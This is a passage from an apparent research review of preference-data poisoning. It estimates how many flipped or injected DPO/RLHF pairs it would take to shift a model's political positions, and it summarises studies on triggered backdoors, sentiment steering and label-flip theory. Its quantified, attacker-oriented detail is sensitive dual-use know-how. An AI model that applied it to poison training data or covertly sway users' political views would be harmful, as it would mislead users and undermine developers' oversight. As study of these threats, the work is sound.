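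### How much politics is in the training data?

Ceron and colleagues also examined where models' positions might come from. They used language models to classify documents sampled from the training datasets of three open model families as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of documents in the pre-training datasets leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the datasets for later training. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many in the pre-training datasets.

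The preference data came from OLMo 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained with DPO. Of about 224,000 documents, 1.88% leaned left and 0.42% leaned right. The SFT data was more lopsided, with more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. These percentages leave out balanced discussions of contested issues, which the classifier counted as neutral. When Ceron and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels, it missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the real imbalance may be larger.

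They then measured how far the documents and the models each favoured one side on each of eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. For Pythia, the oldest of the three model families, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

The 0.88 figure is limited evidence because each correlation rests on only eight points, and Ceron and colleagues say they did not test causation. A high correlation means that the issues come in roughly the same order in the data and in the model, but the strength of the positions may still differ. For OLMo 3, the model trained with DPO had a correlation of 0.93 with its preference data, but the base model already had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with its pre-training data, before any training on preference pairs. Since the datasets mostly lean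 the same way on the same issues, the preference data may have reinforced the model's positions or merely matched them. Only an experiment that changes the pairs and retrains the model can show which happened.

Evidence on base models is generally less reliable, because they are bad at answering questions. Rozado found that 42% of their responses to test questions were invalid, and his grading matched the automated grader's on only 56% of a sample of their answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* found a mild left lean in base models' policy recommendations, which fits the weak but similar signal in Ceron and colleagues' results.

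### Do untampered reward models take sides?

In PPO, the reward model's political lean matters as well as the language model's. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) measured this lean in three public reward models, using 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider for larger models, though the models also differed in their training data.

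Human preferences could explain that result if the labellers leaned left. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained 12 more reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of Pythia and four datasets of facts from which they removed the little political content they found. Eleven of the 12 still favoured the left-leaning statements on average. A simple model of word sequences showed a similar lean on one of the datasets, which suggests that writing style explains the lean there, but style did not explain it on the other three.

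GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, and if it wrote the left-leaning ones more fluently, part of the gap would reflect writing quality. The lean also varied by topic, with both groups of reward models favouring the left on climate, energy and labour unions but the right on taxation. An attacker interested in taxes would therefore face a different starting point from one interested in unions, even with the same reward model.

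*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a different pattern when it scored the answer options to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Its seven reward models best matched the views of less-educated people from the American South, and tended to match groups with more extreme ideologies, on either side, less well. Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposed statements scored higher, while Elle compared the spread of scores over all the options with the spread of opinion in each group. In Elle's comparison, a reward model that scores every option about the same may come out closest to a group whose members disagree. "Left-leaning" therefore reasonably describes how these models rank partisan statements, but not how they match public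 opinion.

Part of any lean may come from the language model used to build the reward model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, on identical preference data. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference narrowed with more training but took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to overcome, and even then a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others. These words are not political positions, and the preference pairs were general ones, not chosen to reduce the difference. Still, if political leans persist in the same way, two developers who train on the same tampered dataset could end up with models that take different political positions.

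### Why the starting point matters to an attacker

The more strongly a model opposes a position, the larger the reward gap an attacker needs to bring it round. Under the ideal solution that PPO and DPO both aim for, a reference model that opposes a rent cap by 3 to 2 becomes evenly split with a reward gap of $0.41\beta$ in the cap's favour. If it opposes the cap by 9 to 1, the gap has to be $2.2\beta$, more than five times as large. Pushing a model further in the direction it already leans takes less effort but also achieves less. Going from 90% to 95% in favour hardly changes what users read, and the shift is slightly too small to detect reliably with 200 independent prompts.

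The number of honest pairs on an issue determines how much opposing data the attacker faces. Ceron and colleagues counted the documents for and against each policy in a preference dataset of about 314,000 documents, which appears to belong to OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. The last two columns of the table show how many pairs an attacker would have to flip or inject to produce a tie, assuming each document counts as one pair won by the side it favours.

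| Policy | For | Against | Flips for a tie | Injected pairs for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on migration | 76 | 160 | 42 | 84 |
| Tougher law and order | 311 | 485 | 87 | 174 |
| More environmental protection | 1,312 | 73 | 620 | 1,239 |
| Civil rights and minority protections | 2,796 | 221 | 1,288 | 2,575 |

By this simple estimate, reaching a tie on civil rights requires flipping about 0.4% of the dataset, roughly 30 times the 0.013% needed for migration. A poisoning rate that is more than enough for one issue could therefore be far too low for another in the same dataset.

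The true numbers of pairs would differ, because a document that takes a side is not the same as a comparison that side won. If both responses in a pair want tighter migration limits, the label does little to shift the model towards either side, and flipping it gains the attacker almost nothing. The useful pairs are those in which the two responses disagree, and there may be far fewer of them. An attacker who can only flip labels may run out of useful pairs before the model's position changes, while one who injects text can add as many as will go unnoticed. On a new issue, such as a local referendum announced last month, there may be no honest pairs at all. The attacker then has no labels to flip, but there are also no honest pairs to counteract injected ones, and the model is unlikely to have a firm position from pre-training.

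## How many injected pairs does it take to move a position?

A simple count of documents in one public preference dataset suggested that 84 injected pairs would produce a tie on migration limits and 2,575 would produce a tie on civil rights. In experiments, researchers have tampered with between 1% and 10% of a preference dataset, and the effect on what a model writes about a person, company or topic has ranged from a change in nearly every answer to hardly any change. Most of them measured the effect by counting mentions or grading sentiment. The most useful experiment would mix a small share of injected pairs with ordinary ones and then measure the model's position on a policy. No such experiment has come to light, though one may exist.

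### Praise and criticism for a chosen name

The usual starting point is a 2024 experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, who used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (349,000 training pairs) and the 44,000 helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF. They chose six names: Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Shell. On each dataset, they tried to produce favourable mentions of each name in one attack and unfavourable mentions in another, for a total of 24 attacks. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the injected text by reworking a good existing answer to mention the name in the intended tone. The table shows the kinds of pair they added.

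| Chosen response | Rejected response | Added to Stanford Human Preferences | Added to HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the name in the wanted tone | An ordinary answer that lost its original comparison | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Mentions the name in the wanted tone | Mentions the name in the opposite tone | 750 | 500 |
| An ordinary answer that lost its original comparison | Mentions the name in the opposite tone | 750 | 500 |
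| Total | | 3,500 (1% of the original data) | 2,000 (4.6%) |

The language model then went through three rounds of Best-of-N training, with 32 answers sampled per prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more common from round to round and ended up in at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Ten of the 12 attacks aimed at favourable mentions produced them in at least 95% of answers.

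Criticism was much harder to produce. Five of the six failures were attempts at negative mentions that ended at 3% or less: Pfizer and Refugees on HH-RLHF, and Coca-Cola, Planned Parenthood and Shell on the Stanford data. The reward model's starting preferences may partly explain the failures on HH-RLHF. Before any tampering, it scored a critical answer above the original good answer only 14% of the time, compared with 31% for a favourable one. But three of the failures were on the Stanford data, where the untampered reward model scored critical answers slightly higher than favourable ones.

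These results measure how often a model mentions a particular name with a given sentiment. The attackers built their pairs from randomly chosen prompts, so a successfully tampered model brought up the name even when the question was unrelated. Most users would notice if a model praised Planned Parenthood in an answer about car repairs. The test doesn't show how the model would answer a question about abortion law.

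A test of the reward model comes closer to measuring a position. Baumgärtner and colleagues gave it two texts about the same name, one in the tone the attacker wanted and one in the opposite tone. When trained on the clean Stanford data, it scored the text in the attacker's tone higher about half the time. With the 3,500 injected pairs added, it did so 91% to 92% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 73%. PaLM 2 wrote both texts, so the author's style could not explain the result. Favouring a name is simpler than favouring a policy, but a pair of texts for and against rent control would have the same form.

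### Why some attacks stalled

A change in the reward model does not always carry over to the language model. Baumgärtner and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks and found two thresholds. When the reward model preferred injected answers to the original chosen ones less than 82.8% of the time, every attack failed except one against Coca-Cola, which just passed the 10% mark. Every attack succeeded when the language model produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, before any Best-of-N training.

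The 5.3% figure makes sense because, in Best-of-N, the reward model can only pick from answers that the language model has written. If 5.3% of answers contain the wanted mention, a batch of 32 has about an 83% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% do, the chance is about 15%, so most batches contain no such answer for it to pick. These thresholds come from 24 attacks on a single language model, so the exact numbers probably won't apply to other systems.

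The second obstacle may be smaller for an attacker who wants to change a position. Few models mention Shell unprompted, but many will argue for a rent cap in some answers and against it in others, which gives the reward model plenty of both to score. The obstacle remains if the model nearly always takes one side or refuses to take either.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the preference pairs achieved alone, because Baumgärtner and colleagues added the injected responses to the supervised fine-tuning data too. There they made up 5.1% of the Stanford examples and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF examples. When a clean reward model chose among the tampered model's answers, it picked few that contained the mention the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained it.

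### The same dose in 22 models

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, left the supervised data alone and altered only the preference pairs. They trained 22 models with DPO and LoRA on the full HH-RLHF dataset of 160,800 pairs. In 3% of the pairs, or about 4,800, GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the chosen response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. These were triggered attacks, because each altered prompt also ended with a fixed everyday phrase. (The benchmark includes a separate attack that flips labels to make answers worse in some respect, such as helpfulness.)

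The experiment again measured mentions, this time without checking their sentiment. In one altered pair, someone asks about comfortable trousers for boys, and the chosen response brings up what Trump might wear on a casual day, which is neither for nor against him.

The next table shows how much more often the tampered models mentioned each subject when the trigger was present, compared with models trained on clean data.

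| Model | "Trump" (percentage points) | "Immigration" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 95.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | 86.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 47.0 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1b | 2.1 | 35.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Median of all 22 models | 19.6 | 31.6 |

The same 3% poisoning rate had almost no effect on some models and changed most answers from others. Nine of the 22 models shifted by less than 3 points on "Trump", and five shifted by more than 75. Model size does not explain the spread, and even closely related models such as Llama-3-8b and Llama-3.1-8b differed widely. The wording of the trigger mattered just as much. For Llama-3-8b and "Tesla", changing only the trigger phrase moved the result from 5 points to 97. The poisoning rate alone therefore does not predict, even roughly, how far a model will shift.

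Without the trigger, mentions changed by less than 3 points on average in 21 of the 22 models. The 4,800 altered pairs barely affected ordinary users, as the attackers intended, so the figures are a poor guide to attacks that don't use a trigger.

The 3% rate also obscures how far the injected mentions of Trump and immigration outnumbered the original ones. The original training responses mention Trump about 600 times and immigration about 270 times. The attackers added about eight times as many mentions of Trump and about 18 times as many of immigration.

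### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Qwen-1.5-14b and "Trump", the curve is:

$$\log f = 182.42\,r - 5.82$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that mention Trump when the trigger is present, and $r$ is the poisoning rate written as a fraction, so 3% is 0.03. The logarithm must be natural, because the clean model mentioned Trump in 33 of 8,552 answers, or 0.39%. With no tampering, the curve gives 0.30% if the logarithm is natural and 0.00015% if it is base 10.

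At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 1,600 pairs, the curve gives:

$$f = e^{182.42 \times 0.01 - 5.82} = e^{-4.00} \approx 0.018$$

That is 1.8% of answers. When 3% of the data is tampered with, the curve gives 71%, below the 83% that Fu and colleagues measured. On this curve, each extra percentage point of tampered data multiplies the mentions by about six. The curve passes 100% at a rate of 3.2%, so the true relationship must flatten out before then.

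For this model, Fu and colleagues' own curve suggests that a minimal amount of tampered data has little effect, although they conclude that it can change a model substantially. A rate of 0.1%, about 160 pairs, raises the fitted share of mentions only from 0.30% to 0.36%. Most of the increase comes between rates of 2% and 3%, so an attacker with only half the pairs would get much less than half the effect. The curve fits this case closely, but it fits Llama-3-8b and "Trump" much less well. For Phi-2, a small model that resisted the attack, each extra percentage point of tampered data less than doubles the mentions.

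### From mentions to a stance

A more recent experiment measured a stance and used no code phrase. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two models on HH-RLHF with DPO and LoRA after tampering with 10% of the pairs. In each tampered pair, the prompt was about artificial intelligence, the chosen response took a negative stance towards it, and the rejected response gave similar information without the stance. The topic was the trigger, so anyone who raised it could get a slanted answer.

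Before this training, 1% of answers to new prompts about AI took a negative stance. Afterwards, 30% of Pythia-2.8B's answers did, and 7% of Qwen2.5-7B's. These effects are modest for such a large share of injected pairs. On the full dataset, 10% would be about 16,000 pairs.

The models had learned the preference in the pairs almost perfectly. Pythia gave the negative response a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of the tampered pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the preference carried over poorly to new answers because DPO rewards making a response more likely than one particular alternative. If a model has a hundred neutral ways to answer a question about AI, making a critical answer more likely than one of them still leaves the other ninety-nine. Memorization may also have played a part, since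 Wu and colleagues measured these preferences on the training pairs, not on new ones.

This gap affects any estimate based on counting pairs. If the data favors two sides equally often, the model may show no preference when comparing two finished texts but still write for one side more often. The counts of 84 and 2,575 therefore probably understate how many pairs an attacker would need under DPO.

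Of the injection experiments on preference data described so far, this one comes closest to testing a shift in position. However, a negative view of AI in general is less specific than a position on whether governments should license it. The test also measured whether the model volunteered an opinion, and a direct question might have revealed a larger shift. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% could partly reflect chance.

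### Steering with example answers

Much smaller doses have worked in supervised fine-tuning. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open chat model with 7 billion weights. The new examples answered questions about one topic as if the user had also asked for a positive or negative slant. ChatGPT then graded the sentiment of the model's answers to 200 new questions on the topic.

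| Topic | Negative answers when steered negatively | Positive answers when steered positively |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% before, 44.5% after | 82.5% before, 93% after |
| OpenAI | 6% before, 72% after | 82% before, 97% after |
| Abortion | 10% before, 32% after | 35.5% before, 73% after |

Abortion was the hardest topic to steer in the negative direction. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data is full of long-running arguments about abortion, and that opinions on newer subjects such as OpenAI are easier to override. This is plausible, but their other results weaken the case. Positive answers on abortion rose by 37.5 points, more than on either of the other topics, though those had less room to rise. The researchers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write the slanted examples, and when they told that model to be negative about abortion, only 34% of its answers were. Alpaca,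 trained on those examples, gave negative answers 32% of the time, which was therefore close to the most that such training could achieve.

Sentiment is also a particularly poor measure of a position on abortion. An answer can describe abortion as painful and distressing and still support a legal right to it. The grader would record the tone of that answer but not its position on the law, which is what a voter would care about.

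Most of the effect came from the first few dozen examples, whereas in the preference experiment with Qwen and "Trump", the first few hundred pairs had almost no effect. Using 26 examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 examples raised them to 40%. Using more than 520 had no further effect.

Later research confirmed that supervised training is sensitive to small amounts of slanted data. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that 100 ideological examples could shift a model's leaning, even when they were only 2% of the training data. GPT-3.5 was easier to shift than the smaller Llama-2-7B. The paper measured ideology on subjects such as guns, which is closer to a position than sentiment is.

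These small numbers don't carry over to preference pairs. When Fu and colleagues moved their attack from the preference stage to the supervised stage, its average success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points for Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8b. Qwen-1.5-14b, already very vulnerable, went from 81.9 to 96.7. Whether a developer reuses preference data for supervised fine-tuning could therefore matter more than whether the attacker supplied one thousand pairs or three.

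### Moving positions on policy

Two studies have used preference pairs to change models' political views directly. In both, every pair favored the target position, so the results show the effect unopposed data can have but don't provide a poisoning rate in the usual sense.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) took 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos, half of them left-wing and half right-wing. To push a model left, they marked agreement with the left-wing statements and disagreement with the right-wing ones as the chosen response. To push it right, they did the opposite. Each statement appeared with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 pairs. They trained two small models, Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using DPO and LoRA, and tested them on statements from European voting advice websites.

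This experiment did measure positions, on eight policy issues including migration, welfare and the environment. On most of these issues, the models moved in the intended direction in all five languages tested. The shifts to the right were larger because the models already leaned left and had more room to move right. Since the left- and right-trained versions went through the same kind of training, the gap between them is hard to attribute to general drift.

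Open-ended answers shifted less. Weeber and colleagues asked the models to write opinionated summaries on the four issues with strong shifts, and had a larger model grade them. The right-trained versions leaned left less than the others, but almost all the models still leaned left. The pairs may have been poorly suited to changing the summaries, because their responses only agreed or disagreed with a statement.

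*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used full-length responses and far fewer pairs. Llama-3-70B wrote opposing answers to political prompts, using posts from Truth Social and Reddit as starting points, producing 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones. Training with DPO and LoRA moved Llama-3-8B in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and in open-ended answers scored by GPT-4. The open-ended test had only five prompts, two of them identical. None asked about a specific policy, so the study shows a change in declared ideology but provides little evidence about any one issue.

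Neither study mixed its pairs with ordinary preference data, and studies that do mix tampered data with ordinary data tend to target something other than political or social positions. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) steers sentiment towards chosen entities in supervised fine-tuning, and its test models include GPT-4.1. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests which of two competing entities a model favours after tampering with its pre-training data. Names are convenient targets for researchers because a program can search for them.

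Weeber and colleagues used 20,000 pairs, an average of 2,500 for each of eight issues. That is roughly ten times the 236 documents that took a side on migration in the public dataset mentioned earlier. Training on these pairs, with no opposing ones, changed answers to agree-or-disagree questions but left most essays on the same side as before. As a rough guess, then, a few dozen injected pairs competing with honest ones are unlikely to reverse a model's position on an established issue through DPO alone. A few thousand well-written injected pairs might, especially if the developer also used them for supervised fine-tuning.

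## How many flipped labels does it take?

Suppose a preference dataset has 44,000 pairs, about as many as the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and 220 of them are issue pairs about rent control. In each of the 220, one response favours a rent cap and the other opposes it. The opposing response is preferred in 176 pairs (80%) and the favouring response in 44. An attacker who wants the model to favour the cap has to close a gap of 132.

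A well-chosen flip narrows the gap by two wins, because it takes a win from one side and gives it to the other, so 66 flips leave each side with 110 wins. An injected pair only adds one win, so it takes 132 of them to reach a tie.

If an attacker can find the issue pairs but doesn't check which side won, four in five flips close the gap by two and one in five widens it by two. Each flip closes the gap by 1.2 on average, so a tie takes about 110 flips.

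| Tampering | Pairs needed for a tie | Compared with the 220 issue pairs | Compared with the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping only issue pairs that the cap lost | 66 | 30% | 0.15% |
| Flipping issue pairs at random | 110 | 50% | 0.25% |
| Injecting pairs that the cap wins | 132 | 60% | 0.30% |
| Flipping pairs at random across the dataset | 22,000 | 50% | 50% |

Once the preference labels are evenly split, each further flip or injected pair makes the data favour the rent cap more. The 66 flips are a tiny share of the dataset only because so few of its pairs are about rent control.

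### What the count leaves out

When the labels are tied, the reward gap between the two answers is zero, and under the ideal solution for PPO and DPO, the trained model keeps the reference model's preference. If the reference model opposes a cap by 3 to 1, the trained model will still do so after the 66 flips that tie the labels. Bringing the model to an even split takes 72 flips when beta is 0.1 and 96 when beta is 0.5.

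The other 43,780 pairs also matter, because some may concern zoning, landlords or price controls on other goods, and a model can carry a preference over from one subject to another, even when the two are only remotely related. For example, most of the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on non-political facts still favoured left-leaning statements. This effect could help or hinder the attacker, and the count doesn't show which.

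In many real issue pairs, unlike these, neither response takes the attacker's side. Suppose only 88 of the 220 pairs compare a response supporting the cap with one opposing it, and the supporting response loses in 70 of those. The attacker then needs just 26 flips to reach a tie, but has only 70 useful labels to flip.

### Random and selected flips under DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested how much the choice of pairs matters. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 pairs, to train Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion weights with DPO and LoRA. They tried to make the models' answers harmful, so the study measured harmfulness rather than political or social positions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to 200 test prompts from 1 (least) to 5 (most), and a reward model trained on the clean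 data provided a second score.

Most of the experiments used triggered attacks, in which the researchers swapped the labels of some pairs and added a trigger to the end of those prompts. An annotator who can only pick the better response could not do this, because it requires editing the prompt.

They picked the pairs either at random or by score. The score measured how strongly a model trained on the clean data favoured the chosen response, and they picked the pairs with the highest scores. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2's answers when the trigger was present. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

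| Poisoning rate | Tampered pairs (approx.) | Random, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, 212 selected pairs had about the same effect as 1,700 random ones (3.42 and 3.43). The study's best-known claim, that tampering with 0.5% of the data is enough, is based on this result. But the result depends on long training. After two epochs, the same 212 pairs had hardly any effect, and random tampering at 4% did more. The gap in the reward model's scores was also wider after five epochs, at 2.46 for the selected pairs and 3.02 for the random ones. With selected pairs, this gap was smaller for Mistral than for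 Llama 2 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% (1.62 against 2.46) but larger at 1% (4.57 against 2.95).

Lowering beta made the attack stronger in tests on Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of the pairs tampered.

Selecting pairs by score is less useful to an attacker who doesn't know which model will train on the data, because the best pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top-scoring 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Someone tampering with a public dataset would therefore lose much of the advantage of selecting by score. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the longer preprint of the study, describes preference training as generally robust to random tampering. Selected flips are more worrying, especially because the anomaly detectors the researchers tried missed many tampered pairs.

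### Why the 0.5% figure does not apply to positions

Without a trigger, the attack on Mistral needed far more data. Flipping 25% of the labels (roughly 10,600), selected by score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% (roughly 21,300) at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues call even the lower figure impractical for a real attacker.

The untriggered figure is 50 times the triggered one because flips without a trigger have to outweigh all the honest pairs about harmful requests. No honest pair contained the trigger, so triggered flips had none to outweigh. An attempt to change a model's position for everyone would also have to outweigh honest pairs, so the 0.5% figure for triggered flips doesn't apply to it.

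Even the 25% result shows only that the selected flips roughly cancelled the harmlessness training, not that they reversed it. Their effect matched that of flipping half of all labels at random, which leaves the labels with no information about which response is better. The simple count gives the same two figures for a dataset in which one side wins 75% of the pairs, since a tie then takes 25% of the labels if they are chosen well, or 50% if they are chosen at random. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the pairs in HH-RLHF cover many kinds of harm.

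Changing a model's position on a single issue may take far fewer flips than 25% of the dataset. Nearly all the pairs in the experiment had some bearing on harmlessness, so a quarter of the dataset was also about a quarter of the relevant pairs. If 220 of the 44,000 pairs concern the issue, a quarter of them is 55 flips, or 0.125% of the dataset. A platform that flips labels only on its chosen topic, like the one Entezami and Naseh studied, can likewise flip fewer labels. But applying the harmfulness result to rent control is a guess, because these experiments did not measure a position on any issue.

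### What one flip does to training

A theoretical result explains why a flip is worth more than an injected pair. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified kind of language model, called log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')\big)}$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes a prompt and a response. Training changes only the weights $\theta$, which set how much each feature counts. In a real language model, training also changes the features.

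For each pair, let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. Let $z$ be the lead that the model currently gives the chosen response, measured as in the DPO loss. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For an honest label and its flipped version, the gradients are:

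$$g_{\text{honest}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v \qquad\qquad g_{\text{flipped}} = \beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$$

Because $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ always add up to one, the difference between the two gradients is simply:

$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{honest}} = \beta v$$

The change in the gradient does not depend on the weights $\theta$. For a one-point lead, the honest label pulls with a strength of 0.27 and the flipped label pulls the opposite way with a strength of 0.73. For a three-point lead, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95. The total change is their sum, which is 1 in both cases. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training, and anyone who knows the features can calculate the shift in advance.

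An injected copy of the same comparison adds its own pull but, unlike a flip, doesn't remove an honest one. When the two answers are tied, that pull is 0.5, which gives the two-to-one ratio in the count. The ratio grows if the attacker wants more than a tie. To give the cap a one-point lead in the example, the attacker needs about 117 flips or 434 injected pairs, a ratio of 3.7 to 1.

### Flips that add up and flips that don't

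To turn the model into a particular target model, the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts cancel the clean data's gradient at that target. Yang and colleagues use this to derive a minimum number of flips:

$$\text{flips} \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

The numerator is the length of the clean gradient at the target, which measures how strongly the unflipped data would pull a model away from that target. The features are scaled so that no single flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. Meeting the bound is necessary but does not guarantee that a suitable set of flips exists.

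Lowering beta weakens the unflipped labels as well as the flipped ones, because the gradients from both contain beta as a factor. It also lets the finished model move further from the reference. The bound holds the clean gradient fixed, so it leaves out the first effect and can seem to show that lowering beta protects a model, which would contradict the experiments on Llama 2.

The combined effect of the flips depends on how similar the directions of their shifts are. If all 66 shifts are the same size, they add up to 66 times a single shift when they point the same way, but only $\sqrt{66}$, or about 8, times when they are all at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use this relationship to identify cases in which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Pairs about one issue probably have more in common than pairs drawn from the whole dataset, so flips that all favour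 the same side should reinforce one another. That would make a model's position on one issue easier to shift than its politics as a whole, though the researchers didn't test this.

Their experiments used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from DistilBERT, a small, older language model that they kept fixed. In one test, they picked 7 of 50 pairs to flip, calculated the target those flips would produce, and used two search methods to find the labels to change. Both found all seven. After retraining on the flipped labels, the log-linear model was 0.224 away from the clean one on a measure of the difference between their probabilities. In the tests that compared attacked models with their targets, the distance was only about 0.012.

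A second test hid 10 flips among 401 pairs. The search worked better when the researchers used pairs with dissimilar features, because similar pairs are easy to mistake for one another. Flipping similar pairs has a stronger combined effect but makes the exact set of flips harder to recover.

These tests confirm the mathematics but do not show that an attacker can reach a target they choose. The researchers built each target from a small set of flips, so a solution always existed. They flipped 14% of the pairs in the first test and 2.5% in the second. The log-linear model ranked existing responses and did not write new ones.

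A follow-up applied the same result to much larger attacks. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training pairs, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test. When they flipped the pairs with the largest possible shifts, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and tampered models was 0.155. On average, a response drawn from the clean model is then about 17% more probable under the clean model than under the tampered one. This is a modest change for such a large attack, but it is an average over all subjects, and the change on any one subject could be much larger. The paper is mainly about training methods that limit the damage, and at lower poisoning rates the distortion from those methods could exceed the effect of the flips.

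For a neural language model, the difference between the honest and flipped gradients still has an exact formula, but its value changes as the weights change. If an attacker calculates it for one version of the model, the result may be wrong a few hundred steps later. Cancelling the gradient at the target also doesn't guarantee that training will end there, because a neural network's loss can have many low points. The difference is constant for a reward model with fixed features and a single trainable output layer, but the effect on the language model then depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

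### Finding the cheapest set of flips

Different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. Suppose two pairs compare nearly the same two responses, and an attack flips one label to favour a rent cap and the other to oppose it. The flips cancel out, so the attacker could leave both labels alone. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) used this redundancy in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* to calculate how few labels an attack could flip and still have the same effect.

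They start from an existing attack and look for the smallest change in the labels that would train the same reward model. Let $\delta$ be a list with one entry per pair: 1 or −1 for a flip, depending on its direction, and 0 for an unchanged label. Let $P\delta$ be the part of that list that affects the reward model once redundant changes have cancelled. When the features are fixed, the minimum cost is at least:

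$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the largest absolute value among the entries. The upper bound has a more complicated formula but never exceeds the number of flips in the original attack.

The rent control example shows what the bounds mean. Start from the attack with 110 random flips, of which 88 help the cap and 22 hurt it, for a net gain of 66. If all 220 pairs compare the same two answers, $P$ replaces every entry with the average, which is 66/220, or 0.3. The lower bound is then:

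$$\frac{220\times 0.3^2}{0.3} = 66$$

The upper bound is 110, so the bounds match the two ways of flipping labels in the count. The true minimum is the lower bound.

In a real dataset, how many flips an attacker can save depends on the number of pairs per feature. With few features and many pairs, a lot of labels are interchangeable. On artificial data, Kusaka and colleagues found that attacks could use fewer flips once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. They also proved that adding features to a fixed set of pairs can't reduce the number of flips an attack needs.

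They then tried the method on three language models trained with DPO. The original attack, RLHFPoison, flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer and uses no trigger. The table shows the approximate number of flips and how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean data.

| Dataset and model | Flips before | Flips after | Extra length before | Extra length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
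| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 8,040 | 5,600 | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 8,040 | 5,640 | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8,040 | 6,430 | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,700 | 3,200 | 44% | 40% |
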